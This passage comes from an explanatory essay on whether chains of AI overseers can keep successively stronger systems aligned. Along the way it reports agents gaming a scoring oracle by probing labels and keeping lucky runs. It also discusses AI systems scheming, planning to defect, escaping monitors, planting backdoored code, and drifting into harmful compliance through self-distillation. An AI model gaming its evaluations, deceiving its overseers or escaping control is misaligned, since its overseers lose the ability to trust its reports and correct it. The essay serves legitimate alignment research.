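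If people can keep checking an overseer's verdicts, the other kinds of continuity matter much less, because they will notice an abrupt failure and can stop. Checking can't help after an irreversible disaster, but it would catch an overseer that had begun to approve bad research. However, being able to check tasks doesn't make them alike. People can check both a chess move and a predicted protein structure, but skill at one is no evidence of skill at the other.

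If people couldn't check an overseer's verdicts, they would have to infer that it is still reliable because everything else has changed slowly. Clymer's method of withholding known answers keeps verdicts checkable for longer, but only while the successor's real work resembles questions that already have recorded answers. Even if approximate continuity holds, it establishes only the first row of the table.

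### A change of mind at some threshold

Small steps would also give false comfort if a system's outlook could change abruptly while its abilities improved smoothly. Some critics expect this at around human level. They argue that an AI able to faithfully imitate an outstanding alignment researcher for three months could already reflect on itself and combine its scattered tendencies into aims of its own. It might then become dangerous before the chain had begun.

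One commenter on *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* gives a reason for putting the threshold there. People who do a year of valuable research constantly use general problem-solving to work out what went wrong and whether the project is still worth doing. An AI that can do the same can presumably also ask why it is doing the research at all, and what would happen if it escaped and took charge. The commenter once had considerable hope for gradual self-correction, but now warns that an AI without human limitations might think it foolish not to consider taking power. Its assigned task would not have changed, but it would now see many alternatives to doing that task.

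Even under approximate continuity, a system that gets slightly better at planning every month may one month become good enough to see that escape is possible. Its overseer might not recognise the change, since the overseer might never have had such a thought itself.

Developers might avoid the threshold by building research agents that cannot reason so generally. The commenter who placed the threshold at general problem-solving concedes that this is possible, but doesn't think AI development is heading that way. Such agents might also produce huge amounts of poorly thought-out research, leaving people to work out what any of it meant for alignment.

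Clymer says he would not be surprised if the simulated researchers turned dangerous by default. He thinks preventing this is most of the work people have to do, and that each trustworthy system would then do the same for its successor. He hopes a plan to behave well now and defect later would be detectable in a system's thoughts, but critics dispute whether training against such thoughts would remove them or only hide them.

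How much the small steps help depends heavily on where the threshold lies. If it comes before the first system is useful, people have to get past it without a trusted AI, and dividing the later work into small steps doesn't help them do that. If it comes later, a system below it has to judge one above it, and that step is large even if the two score similarly on ordinary tests. Clymer's argument works best if there is no such threshold, or if the first system is already past it and people have confirmed that it can still be trusted.

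### Systems that correct their own faults

Unless faults get repaired, the small-steps argument needs each link to preserve alignment almost perfectly. Its defenders claim that systems that start out good enough will repair faults in themselves and their successors. Clymer compares alignment to a ball in a bowl. A small change in the task nudges the ball up the side, and it rolls back as the AI agents find and fix whatever the change broke, but a large change knocks it out of the bowl. If alignment works this way, dividing a large change into small ones can help, provided the agents have time to make repairs in between. Clymer says he doesn't know whether it does.

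The idea goes back to Paul Christiano, who argued that corrigibility has such a basin. An AI is corrigible if it lets people correct it and helps them do so. Suppose a mostly corrigible AI discovers that training has given it a habit of playing down bad news. Its developers would want to fix this, so it tells them, and the next version is more corrigible. An AI with a slightly wrong goal has no similar reason to help, because if its goal were replaced, the original would go unmet.

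Clymer's version is a basin of instruction following, in which AI systems that follow instructions in some situations build systems that follow them in more. The first agents need only follow instructions reliably on hard research projects. Clymer hopes that agents at the end of the chain would keep democratic institutions in power even if they could rule the world as they pleased. He doubts that most people, including ethical ones, would do so, and his approach is meant to spare developers the much harder task of starting with an AI that would.

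One commenter reads Yudkowsky and Soares as expecting drift to make alignment worse, and as thinking that improvement by chance is very unlikely. The commenter replies that parents often want their children to be better people than they are and try to raise them that way. This shows that a maker can aim for something better than itself, but it is weaker evidence that an AI would succeed, because children start out with much the same nature as their parents.

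Self-correction is also less likely to work if every agent has the same fault. Clymer imagines a piece of philosophy that persuades one copy of a model to change its values. Every other copy might find it just as persuasive, leaving none to report the problem, whereas a human overseer might have noticed the idea spreading. He therefore requires that the agents' failures be no more correlated with one another than with human failures. Developers could try to meet this requirement by using varied agents that fail in different ways and watch for one another's mistakes.

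Computer security is a less encouraging comparison. Programmers have fixed security holes for decades and learned from each repair, yet the number of holes has not fallen steadily towards zero. A commenter on Clymer's essay attributes this to new features, which keep giving attackers new places to look. More capable AI systems would likewise fail in new ways. Fixing an overseer's habit of inventing facts, for example, would make it a better overseer in general, but the commenter doubts that it would be much better at stopping its successor from flattering people.

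This objection is strongest if alignment means having learned to handle thousands of separate cases. The commenter accuses defenders of inconsistency, because they let alignment build up gradually, case by case, but expect it to carry over to new levels of capability as though it had a single core. Corrigibility is the best candidate for such a core, since the wish to be corrected can apply to faults nobody has yet thought of. But the AI must also be able to recognise a fault or know when to ask.

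This is why Greenblatt asks for more than corrigibility. In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026), he considers what it would take for people to hand AI systems almost all the work of building aligned successors, handling outside threats and making strategic decisions. The first systems would have to be aligned, wise and competent enough to make later ones more so, without causing a catastrophe on the way. He calls this a Basin of Good Deference. A perfectly obedient AI could fall outside it by making a bad decision about when to build something more powerful. Greenblatt would have people compensate for the AI's weaknesses, perhaps by making strategic decisions themselves at first, until the systems work too fast for human help to be practical.

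He mostly assumes that someone has dealt with scheming separately, though he considers it a large part of the difficulty. He also sets aside tampered training data, attempts by outsiders to hijack the AI, and the possibility that the AI behaves differently because it detects a test. He thinks AI systems given a good start have a "pretty high" chance (">90%?") of managing the risks, even with only a small or moderate lead over outside dangers, such as one month.

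The figure is therefore Greenblatt's estimate for the later part of the chain, after people have dealt with most of the threshold critics' worries. Someone who saw a 50% chance of reaching that starting point would put the overall chance of success at about 45%.

He is less sure about the basin itself, writing that it is unclear how it works, how easy it is to get into, "and whether this is real", though he feels fairly confident that something like it exists. He worries more that it may be very hard to reach. Making the next handover go well is an open-ended task whose results people can't check effectively, so it is difficult to train an AI to do it properly or to know whether it has. If there is no basin, he says, people could still defer to AI systems on other tasks but would have to aim for a different outcome, such as a pause of several decades while human researchers work on alignment.

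Staying in the basin also takes effort that could have gone into making the systems more capable. Redwood Research suggests this extra effort might be negligible if researchers found methods that worked at every scale before the handover, or it might be ten times the effort spent on capabilities. If it is high and a rival is close behind, the systems may have to move on before they finish their repairs, unless they can gain time by slowing the rival or arranging an agreement. They may not know how much repair they still need, because measuring these qualities can be harder than improving them.

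Greenblatt would make the handover to systems with close to the minimum capability needed, and no more capable than top human experts. He thinks such systems are less likely to scheme and easier to oversee than smarter ones. They could still run more than 30 times as fast as people, so a month's lead would give each one the equivalent of two and a half years of work.

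## How errors add up over a chain of small steps

Smaller steps make each handover easier but require more handovers, and each one can go wrong. Whether a long chain is safer than one big jump depends partly on how much the risk of each step falls as the steps get smaller, and on what later systems do with the mistakes they inherit.

### When every step has to succeed

The simplest way to estimate the risk is to assume that each step either works or fails, that a single failure ruins the chain, and that failures are independent. If each of 20 steps has a 99% chance of working, the whole chain has a 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, chance of working. With a 95% chance per step, that falls to about 36%.

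To give a 20-step chain a 95% chance of success, developers would need each step to work about 99.7% of the time. They would also have trouble proving this. Even if every trial handover succeeded, they would need more than 1,100 trials to be 95% confident of a rate that high, and the trials would have to resemble the real handovers.

Several small steps can still be safer than one large one. Suppose a single large step would fail 40% of the time. Two steps of half the size are safer if each fails less than about 23% of the time. If halving the step cuts its risk from 40% to 10%, both small steps succeed 81% of the time, compared with 60% for the single large step.

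But some risks don't shrink as the steps get smaller. A bug in the training code or an outsider who tampers with the data can ruin a small handover as easily as a large one. If such risks total 2% per handover, a chain of 100 small steps has at most about a 13% chance of success.

In a real chain, failures would probably not be independent. If one shared blind spot causes them all, 20 steps may be little riskier than one, because a chain either has the blind spot or doesn't. But if one overseer's mistake makes the next overseer worse, the risk of a long chain can be higher than these figures.

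### When mistakes shrink or grow

So far, any failure has been final. But an overseer might also pass on a small fault that its successor repairs, or one that its successor makes worse. A toy model allows for both:

**error at the next step = *a* × error now + *b***

The error could be the share of verdicts that an overseer gets wrong. Each handover multiplies the inherited error by *a* and adds new error, *b*. If *a* is 0.5, each system corrects half of the error it inherits. If *a* is 1.2, the inherited error grows by a fifth. The model and its numbers are only an illustration and aren't based on measurements of any real chain.

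Suppose that the first system makes no errors and that each handover adds one percentage point, so *b* is 0.01.

| *a* | Error after 5 steps | Error after 20 steps | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.019 | 0.020 | Settles at 0.02 |
| 0.9 | 0.041 | 0.088 | Settles at 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.20 | Rises by 0.01 at every step |
| 1.2 | 0.074 | Above 0.5 since step 14 | Rises faster and faster |

An overseer that answers "sound" or "flawed" may be no more useful than a coin toss when its error is 50%. But after five steps, even the worst of these chains has an error of only about 7%, so developers watching the early steps could easily mistake a chain that was getting steadily worse for one that was about to level off.

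People who disagree about whether AI systems will correct their own faults are largely disagreeing about whether *a* is below 1. Clymer's ball in a bowl and Christiano's basin of corrigibility both describe chains in which *a* is below 1. People who expect faults to persist or grow think that *a* is 1 or more. The value of *a* could also depend on the size of the error, since the ball rolls back only while it is still in the bowl. If so, one bad step could undo the corrections made over many earlier steps.

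Making the steps smaller reduces *b*, the new error per step, but may not change *a*. If *a* is 1.2, cutting *b* to a tenth means the error passes 0.5 at step 26 instead of step 14. But if each step is also a tenth of the size, the chain needs ten times as many steps, so it fails after a shorter total distance than before.

Quintin Pope, in a research agenda developed with Owen Dudney and Roman Engeler, describes one way that *a* could exceed 1. Suppose a model filters its successor's training data, removing any text that seems factually implausible. If the model is slightly biased against a group of people, it will tend to remove favourable texts about them and keep hostile ones. Its successor will then be more biased, and will remove even more of the favourable texts when it filters data for the next model.

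Pope compares this to a known problem with language models. When a model trained only on human writing generates text, it has to continue from its own output, including any small mistakes. It never learned to recover from those mistakes, so each one makes the next more likely, and the text can degenerate into repetitive nonsense. This is a reason to worry about long chains, but the agenda includes no experiment measuring how large the effect would be.

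### A theorem about gradual change

The closest mathematical results concern classifiers whose data change over time. *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (Kumar, Ma and Liang, 2020) studies how a classifier can stay accurate when only the oldest data have correct labels.

Their procedure looks a lot like a chain of overseers. Researchers train the first classifier on correctly labeled examples. That classifier labels a batch of slightly different examples, and the researchers train a new classifier on those labels as if they were all correct. The new classifier labels the next batch, and so on, with nobody supplying correct labels after the start.

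In one experiment, the classifiers sorted American high-school yearbook photographs by gender. A classifier trained on photographs from 1905 to 1935 was right about 98% of the time on other photographs from those years, but only 75% of the time on photographs from 1969 to 1973. Accuracy on the later photographs rose to 77% when Kumar and colleagues retrained the classifier directly on its own labels for them, and to 84% when they instead retrained it in steps through the intervening years, using its own labels at each step.

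The difference was much larger for handwritten digits rotated by up to 60 degrees. Direct retraining reached 33% accuracy and gradual retraining reached 88%. Extra data alone cannot explain the gap, because retraining on all the intermediate digits at once reached only 38%.

The researchers then tried replacing the digits gradually instead of turning them all a little further at each step. They swapped a twentieth of the nearly upright digits for digits turned by 55 to 60 degrees, then another twentieth, until they had replaced them all. Each batch closely resembled the one before, but the gradual method reached only 33.5%, about the same as the direct jump.

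Suppose developers want to move the 24-month research agent into diplomacy by making 5% of its cases negotiations, then 10%, then 15%. Most of each batch would be familiar, but the negotiations would be just as unfamiliar as if the developers had introduced them all at once. To copy the method that worked, they would have to find cases between research and negotiation.

### How fast the errors can grow

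Kumar and colleagues also proved a limit on how much worse each classifier can be than the last. They measured a classifier's loss, a score from 0 to 1 that counts wrong answers in full and unconfident right answers in part. Leaving out a term for limited sample size, their result is:

**new loss ≤ [2 / (1 − *s*)] × old loss + *m***

Here, *s* is how far the examples move in one step, as a fraction of the margin, the gap the classifier is trained to keep between the examples and its dividing line. The value *m* is the lowest loss any allowed classifier could achieve on the new examples. The result assumes that a straight dividing line can separate most examples of the two classes at every stage, that no example moves as far as the margin in one step, and that each class's share of the examples stays the same.

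This has the form of the toy model, with *a* equal to 2 / (1 − *s*), so *a* is at least 2 even for tiny steps. If the examples move by a tenth of the margin at each step, a starting loss of 1% could pass 50% after five steps, even if *m* is zero.

That is only an upper limit, and real classifiers may do much better. But Kumar and colleagues also constructed a case in which the loss does grow exponentially, doubling every two steps. A starting loss of 1% reaches 50% within 14 steps, even with unlimited unlabelled data.

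They also found that errors correct themselves in a more orderly setting, where the examples of each class form a round cloud and the two clouds drift slowly without coming too close together. The procedure ends with exactly the best classifier for the final data if unlabelled data are unlimited and the first classifier is within a set distance of the best one, much as Clymer's ball has to start inside the bowl. Inherited error disappears at every step, so *a* is effectively zero. So even for simple classifiers, gradual change can lead to either self-correction or runaway error, depending on the structure of the data.

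Wang, Li and Zhao (2022), in *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation*, proved a much more optimistic limit for a wider range of classifiers. Leaving out a smaller term that shrinks as the total amount of data grows, it is roughly:

**final error ≤ starting error + *C* × (*D* + *T*/√*n*)**

Here *D* is the total distance the data move over the whole chain, *T* is the number of steps, *n* is the number of unlabelled examples at each step, and *C* is a constant. Nothing multiplies the starting error, so *a* is 1 in terms of the toy model, and errors add up without compounding.

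Part of the difference between the two results comes from how each classifier learns from the last. In the analysis by Wang and colleagues, the new classifier can copy the old one's scores, which keeps its errors from growing. Kumar and colleagues first turn the scores into yes-or-no labels, and a classifier trained on these can end up with twice the old loss even if the data haven't changed. But in their experiments on rotated digits, accuracy was 84% with yes-or-no labels and 44% with the original scores, because training a classifier to match its predecessor's scores does little to make it adapt. AI overseers could have the same problem, since one that faithfully copied its predecessor's judgment would also copy its inability to judge new kinds of work.

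The evidence that gradual training helps comes mainly from the experiments and from special cases like the drifting clouds. The limit from Wang and colleagues does not show that small steps are better than one jump, or even better than leaving the classifier alone. One of their lemmas implies that a classifier nobody retrains also gets worse by at most a constant times the distance between the old data and the new, and that distance is never longer than the route through the intermediate steps.

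The *T*/√*n* term, however, is a reason not to use too many steps. Each handover adds error because the new classifier learns from a limited sample, and it adds more when there are fewer examples per step. In experiments on four datasets, including the yearbook photographs and the rotated digits, error first fell and then rose as the researchers added steps. *Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2023), a later treatment of the same theory, recommends keeping the intermediate stages close to the shortest path between start and finish when it is possible to construct them.

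Unlike AI overseers in a chain, each classifier answers the same question as the one before, and none gains a new ability. Burns and colleagues' chess-puzzle experiment with models of intermediate size is a closer comparison, because each student was more capable than its teacher. The researchers who trained the classifiers also had the correct labels for the final batch, so they could check whether the chain had worked. Developers at the end of a chain of AI overseers might have no such answers to check against.

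The most important difference from the yearbook photographs is that a misaligned successor might deliberately produce work that looks sound to its overseer. The overseer's mistakes would then be concentrated where they served the successor's goals.

### Contests between overseers and stronger models

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied oversight of an opponent by having language models play four games against one another. In each game, one side acts as the overseer and the other tries to get past it.

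The researchers measured skill with Elo ratings, which come from chess. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should win about ten games in eleven. For general capability, they used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. They gave each model separate ratings for its play on each side of each game, and fitted lines to show how those ratings rose with general capability.

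Finally, they estimated how often a chain of overseers would succeed if the last system were 400 points more capable than the first overseer and the chain used the best number of steps.

| Game | The overseer's job | Effect of greater capability | Estimated success of the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers must work out which player is secretly trying to eliminate them | Helps both sides, and the villagers more | 13.5% |
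| Debate | A judge must decide which of two debaters is right | Helps the judge but not the debaters | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | A reviewer must spot programs with a hidden fault | Helps the attacker more than the reviewer | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor must stop an AI from escaping in a simulated AI company | Helps the monitor and makes little difference to the AI | 9.4% |

A judge in Debate who tossed a coin would be right half the time, so its figure is less impressive than it looks beside the other three. All four estimates are also extrapolations to a 400-point gap. The 14 models in the study spanned only 274 points on the general scale, and the strongest was a version of GPT-4o.

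In Backdoor Code, more capable attackers did better because they more often wrote a fault that worked. Reviewers found working faults just as easily whether a strong or a weak model had written them, so the experiment doesn't show that more capable models were better at hiding them.

Engels and colleagues extend single games to a chain by dividing the capability gap into equal steps. The first overseer faces an opponent one step above it. If the overseer wins, they assume that opponent is trustworthy and make it the overseer in the next game. The chain succeeds only if every overseer wins, so its chance of success is the product of the chances at each step, as in the arithmetic for independent failures.

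Suppose an overseer beats an equally capable opponent 99% of the time, and each extra point of general capability adds one point to a player's rating on either side. The last opponent is 1,200 points more capable than the first overseer. Under the formula in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, the chances are:

| Number of steps | Chance that the chain succeeds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9% |
| 3 | 75% |
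| 7 | 83% |
| 20 | 75% |

Using more, smaller steps helps a lot here, but only up to seven steps. Beyond that, the added chances to fail outweigh the benefit of facing a weaker opponent at each step.

The result depends on the overseer having a large advantage over an equally matched opponent. If equally matched players each win half the time, a single step is always best, and across the same 1,200 points it succeeds only about 0.1% of the time. Dividing the gap into smaller steps therefore doesn't help when judging is no easier than deceiving. This makes the hope that checking work is easier than doing it more precise, because checking has to be easier by a large enough margin for the overseer to keep its advantage at every link.

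In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, the best number of steps grew as the gap widened, because capability helped overseers more than it helped their opponents. In Backdoor Code, two steps were best over a limited range, and beyond that a single step was best.

Engels and colleagues tested only single steps, not a whole chain. They note that in practice one step could affect the next, so errors might compound or fade. They also instructed the AIs to deceive, and an AI that had learned to deceive during training might behave differently. The biggest gap may be the model's assumption that a beaten opponent becomes a trustworthy overseer. A monitor can stop an escape attempt, or a reviewer can find a hidden fault, without changing the other AI's goals or making it honest.

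Developers might also run such a chain more than once. If each run carried a 10% chance of permanently losing control, the chance of still having control would fall below half after seven runs.

### A model that trained itself out of refusing

When *a* is above 1, the toy model describes a small fault that grows as each system trains the next. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) found something similar in real language models.

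In self-distillation, a model acts as both teacher and student. The teacher sees a request with an extra cue, and the student learns to respond like the teacher without seeing the cue. In the recursive version, the updated student becomes the teacher for the next update.

The researchers used two open models, Qwen3 14B and Phi-4 14B, and 20 harmful requests, such as how to build a bomb. Both models initially refused these requests or gave a safe reply. The cue was either the word "Excellent" or the phrase "I like Owls". Adding either cue to a prompt was not enough alone to make the original models more willing to help with harmful requests.

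Even so, the models gradually refused fewer unsafe requests. The researchers tested them on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests that did not include the 20 used in training. With "Excellent" as the cue and the teacher writing the answers, Phi-4's compliance rate rose from 26% to 94% and Qwen3's from 31% to 97%. This took 80 updates for Phi-4 (four passes through the 20 training requests) and 120 for Qwen3 (six passes). When the student wrote the answers, training took longer and compliance rose only to between 47% and 57%.

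These figures show the models near their worst, because Abdel Sadek and colleagues excluded versions that had begun to produce too much nonsense, then chose the pass at which each model was most compliant on a separate set of questions.

Two controls suggest that the repeated handovers caused the change. Compliance did not rise when the researchers kept the original model as the teacher throughout, or when they trained the models directly on the original 20 safe answers. A third cue, "Do not help with my request", also failed to produce the effect. The researchers hypothesize that a harmless cue slightly changes the first few words of the teacher's answer, and that each round builds on the change made by the last. In support of this, they measured that the models changed most at the start of their answers.

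The requests in the main experiments were harmful, despite the word "benign" in the title. Only the cues and the original answers were harmless, and once a model began to comply, it was also training on harmful answers. The effect did not appear in early trials with randomly chosen harmless requests, such as asking how many days there are in a leap year, but it did appear in most runs that mixed harmless and harmful requests. When five of the 20 requests were harmful and the teacher wrote the answers, Phi-4 reached 90% and Qwen3 reached 72%.

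The researchers also produced it with harmless requests alone, but they had to search for the right ones. They used answers from a model that had already gone wrong to find requests that would push a safe model the same way. Training on these raised compliance to 70% for Phi-4 and 83% for Qwen3. So harmless-looking data can be enough, but the experiment doesn't show that a developer would often come across such data by accident.

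In a more realistic version, a second AI played a user who commented on the answers or asked for clear explanations. It was told to accept refusals and not to press for compliance, but Qwen3's compliance still rose from 31% to as much as 64%. In the runs where the simulated user commented on finished answers, it was also told to be positive whatever the model wrote. It therefore praised unsafe answers as readily as refusals, and an overseer that did the same would give a chain no way to correct itself.

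Larger models in the Qwen3 family changed more. Compliance fell slightly in the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, and rose by 64 percentage points in the largest, with 32 billion. If that pattern continued, later systems in a chain would be more prone to this kind of drift, but one family of fairly small models is weak evidence for that.

Developers who checked only that each new model was still capable would have missed the problem. The models did as well as before on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions about things like length and format. Comparing each model with the one just before it might not have helped either, even on a safety test. Qwen3's compliance rose by an average of about half a percentage point per update, which is less than its score varied when the researchers repeated the same test.

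The experiment differs from the chain that Clymer describes. The models were not becoming more capable, complying with harmful requests is different from scheming, and no overseer could reject an answer. Even a crude filter for harmful answers might have stopped the drift early if it stayed the same while the models changed, but if each new model did the filtering itself, the filter could drift too.

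## Evidence on overseers weaker than what they oversee

A capability shift is the easiest shift in a chain of overseers to study by itself. Researchers can keep the subject fixed and have a weak model train a stronger one, or train a model on easy problems and test it on hard ones. They use tasks with known answers so they can measure how much performance is lost. Most of these experiments cover a single step, and only a few compare one large step with several small ones.

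### A weak teacher and a strong student

In December 2023, Burns and colleagues introduced the experimental design that later work has followed. They trained a small model on correct labels for a task, had it label new examples, and then trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. For comparison, they also trained the large model on correct labels. They call it weak-to-strong generalization when the large model does better than the small model that labeled its training data.

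They measure it by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

**PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (student's score with correct labels − teacher's score)**

Suppose the small model answers 60% of test questions correctly, and the large model would answer 90% correctly after training on correct labels. If the large model answers 75% correctly after training on the small model's labels, it has closed 15 points of the 30-point gap, so the PGR is 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the large model did no better than the small one, and a PGR of 1 means the small model's labels worked as well as correct ones. Even a fairly good PGR can leave many mistakes, since the large model in this example is wrong 25% of the time, compared with 10% if it had trained on correct labels.

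The models came from the GPT-4 family, and training the largest took about ten million times as much computing power as training the smallest. They answered 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions, looked for the best first move in chess puzzles, and predicted which of two chatbot answers people would prefer.

| Task | PGR | As the student gets larger than its teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Language questions | Above 0.2 even with very weak teachers, often above 0.5 for the largest students | Rises or stays about the same |
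| Chess puzzles | Above 0.4 for small gaps, near 0 with the smallest teachers | Falls |
| Preferred answers | Usually about 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | Stays low |

Predicting preferences is the closest of these tasks to an overseer's job, because developers use such predictions to score a model's answers during training. It was also the task where weak supervision recovered the least performance.

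Burns and colleagues think a student can beat its teacher because it already learned much of the task in its earlier training on text, so the weak labels only have to bring that out. The teacher's mistakes also seem hard to copy, since larger students agreed with them less often than smaller students did. But a student with unlimited weak labels should in principle learn to imitate its teacher perfectly, which would reduce the PGR to 0. The experiments showed signs of this. When the student was much stronger than its teacher, its accuracy at predicting preferences often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data.

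To discourage copying, the researchers changed the training to also strengthen the student's confidence in its own answers, even where the teacher disagreed. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, the median PGR on language questions rose from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. The change slightly hurt smaller students. This method works when the student's answers are better than the teacher's, as they often were here. It could be dangerous in a chain of overseers because it gives the successor's opinion more weight where the overseer disagrees. If that opinion reflects a bad aim, the training would help preserve the aim.

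### Three small steps at chess

Burns and colleagues tested bootstrapping mainly on the chess puzzles. Each model trained the next larger one, with two models of intermediate size between the smallest and the largest. Only the smallest had learned from correct labels.

When the small teacher trained students directly at chess, accuracy levelled off as the students grew, so a much larger student gained almost nothing extra. When intermediate models split the gap into three smaller steps, accuracy kept rising, and the largest students benefited most. In preliminary experiments on the other tasks, the intermediate models helped only slightly on language questions and not at all on preferences.

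The researchers attribute the difference to how PGR changes with the size of the gap. To see why this matters, suppose the smallest model scores 50%, and the next three would score 60%, 70% and 80% if trained on correct labels.

| | PGR of one large step | PGR of each small step | Final score, one large step | Final score, three small steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small gaps are easier, as in chess | 0.1 | 0.4 | 53% | 68% |
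| Large gaps are easier, as in some language tasks | 0.5 | 0.2 | 65% | 60% |
| Every gap is equally hard | 0.1 | 0.1 | 53% | 56% |

In the bottom row, the small steps do slightly better, yet the real chain did not help at all with preferences. This may be because later teachers passed on inherited mistakes, making their labels less useful than those of a teacher trained on correct answers. The preliminary experiments may also have been too rough to detect a small gain.

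Burns and colleagues consider bootstrapping worth investigating but conclude that simple bootstrapping alone "will not be enough to align models much smarter than their supervisors".

### Why real oversight would be harder

The weak teachers in these experiments had a big advantage because they learned from correct labels on the same kind of problem they later labelled for the student. Their mistakes therefore came from limited ability, not unfamiliar material. Clymer's 12-month agent would have correct verdicts to learn from only for 12-month projects. It would be more like a chess model trained on easy puzzles that has to label hard ones.

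The students may also have had an advantage because the text on which they first trained probably contained answers to many of the language questions, or to similar ones. If a future system discovers things that no person has written down, weak labels might not bring those out as easily. To test whether this advantage explained the results, Burns and colleagues had AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, teach a stronger vision model that had never seen any labels. The student still did much better than AlexNet, so answers in the training data cannot be the whole explanation.

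Copying could also be a worse problem in the real case. GPT-4 had no practice at imitating small language models, whereas systems trained on human writing are likely to become very good at predicting what a human rater would say, including the rater's mistakes.

The experiments also stopped once the student had learned to predict preferences. Burns and colleagues left it to future work to test whether those predictions stay reliable when another model is trained to score well on them, as each successor in a chain would be.

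### Getting more out of weak labels

A strong model might be able to correct a weak model's flawed labels. In a method called label refinement, developers give the strong model several questions with the weak model's answers. The strong model infers what kind of answer people want and writes new answers, which developers then use for training.

Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, studied how far this can go. They assume that a language model has several ways of answering a question, which they call concepts, and that alignment changes how often it uses each one. The strong model has to infer the right concept from flawed examples, and it sometimes infers the wrong one. In their analysis:

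**share of new answers using concept *k* = sum over every concept *j* of (share people want from *j*) × (chance of mistaking *j* for *k*)**

Suppose people always want a careful proof, but the weak model's examples contain so many mistakes that the strong model assigns a 10% chance to people wanting a quick guess. Then a tenth of its new answers will be guesses. Training on more such answers doesn't help, because a tenth of those will be guesses too. The researchers prove that training directly on the weak labels also leaves an error that more data cannot remove.

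They describe a procedure that would find the right mixture of concepts given enough data, but say it may not be practical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning. Their result shows that refinement can be limited by its method as well as by a shortage of data. But the result depends on their assumptions, and other theorists have proved that training on weak labels can succeed under different assumptions. The proofs concern a single handover and don't compare small steps with a large one. In a chain that used refinement, each successor would again have to use its overseer's flawed examples to guess what people wanted.

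Anthropic has since given the problem to AI agents. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, which the newsletter Import AI (2026) covered in April, used a teacher with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and reached 0.97.

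One of the four methods that the researchers tuned by hand trained the strong model to write critiques that would help the weak teacher judge an answer. No hand-tuned method did better than 0.23 on this task, so critiques recovered at most 23% of the gap. This counts against the hope that assistance will let a weak judge keep up, although a teacher this small may not have been able to use a critique well. The debate games run by Engels and colleagues were a little more encouraging, because greater capability helped the judge and not the debaters.

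The agents' figure of 0.97 probably makes their methods look better than they are. They could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so they were in effect tuning their methods on the test. Some trained a model many times from different random starting points and kept the luckiest result. They also found that they could learn the correct label by changing a single answer and checking whether the score went up. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these tricks.

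They therefore tried two of the agents' methods on new tasks. One worked on both mathematics and programming, but the other worked only on mathematics. They also applied a method that had reached a PGR of 0.78 to Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger commercial model. This method estimates which weak labels are likely to be wrong and relies more on the strong model's own predictions in those cases. The improvement was half a percentage point, too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers suspect that they elicited Sonnet's predictions poorly, since they only asked it to choose between two answers without reasoning first. The teacher trained the student directly in all of these tests, so the results don't show whether intermediate models would have helped.

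### From easy problems to hard ones

People could also avoid weak labels by supervising only the problems they can check. A model would learn from correct answers to easy problems, and people would rely on it to do well on harder ones. An overseer with a good record on short projects must generalize in the same way to judge a longer one well.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, found that training on easy questions prepares a model surprisingly well for hard ones. They compared a model trained on easy questions with the same model trained on hard ones, and tested both on hard questions. Their measure resembles PGR, but its baseline is the strong model's score without any training instead of a weak teacher's score. With Llama 2 70B, training on easy questions usually gave between 70% and 100% of the benefit of training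 on hard ones. This held on four datasets and for several measures of difficulty, including school grade and the number of reasoning steps.

The benefit declined as the examples became much easier than the test questions. On college science questions, examples from eighth grade (ages 13 to 14) recovered 74% of the gap, and examples from third grade (ages 8 to 9) recovered 57%. The prompt contained only ten examples, so the model can hardly have learned college science from them. Hase and colleagues think the easy examples bring out knowledge the model already has. They also couldn't rule out that it had seen some of the test questions before.

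People also label easy questions more accurately. Easy questions with 10% of their labels wrong gave better results on hard tests than hard questions with 20% wrong. A few verdicts that people are sure of may therefore be more useful for training an overseer than many doubtful verdicts on harder work. The researchers didn't build a chain, but in their wider comparisons, questions of medium difficulty prepared a model for hard tests only marginally better than easy ones did, which suggests that intermediate steps would have added little.

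In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested whether a judge trained on easier problems can also judge harder ones. They used competition mathematics problems with five levels of difficulty. A model learned to score solutions at levels 1 to 3, and then scored solutions at levels 4 and 5 to help train another model. The second model solved 34.0% of all test problems, compared with 33.0% for the best earlier model of this kind, which had trained on every level.

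Most of the improvement was on easy problems, though. With the judge's help, the share of easy problems the model solved rose from 44.1% to 53.8%. The share of hard problems rose from 14.9% to 16.0%, which is about three more solutions out of roughly 260. When the researchers used a different training algorithm with the same judge on problems of every level, the share of hard problems solved fell to 10.7%.

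The judge was more useful for choosing among finished solutions. It did better than a simple majority vote, especially on hard problems, and a judge with 7 billion parameters could improve the results of a model with 34 billion. In a similar programming test, a model trained only on introductory problems solved 6.0% of interview-level problems with a single answer, and 10.7% when a judge also trained only on introductory problems chose from 16 answers.

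A judge's flaws may matter less when it only chooses among solutions than when another model trains on its scores and can learn to exploit those flaws. If so, overseeing a successor's training is a harder test than reviewing the successor's finished work. Sun and colleagues went straight from levels 1–3 to levels 4–5, so they didn't test whether a judge trained up one level at a time would do better.

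### What counts as a small step

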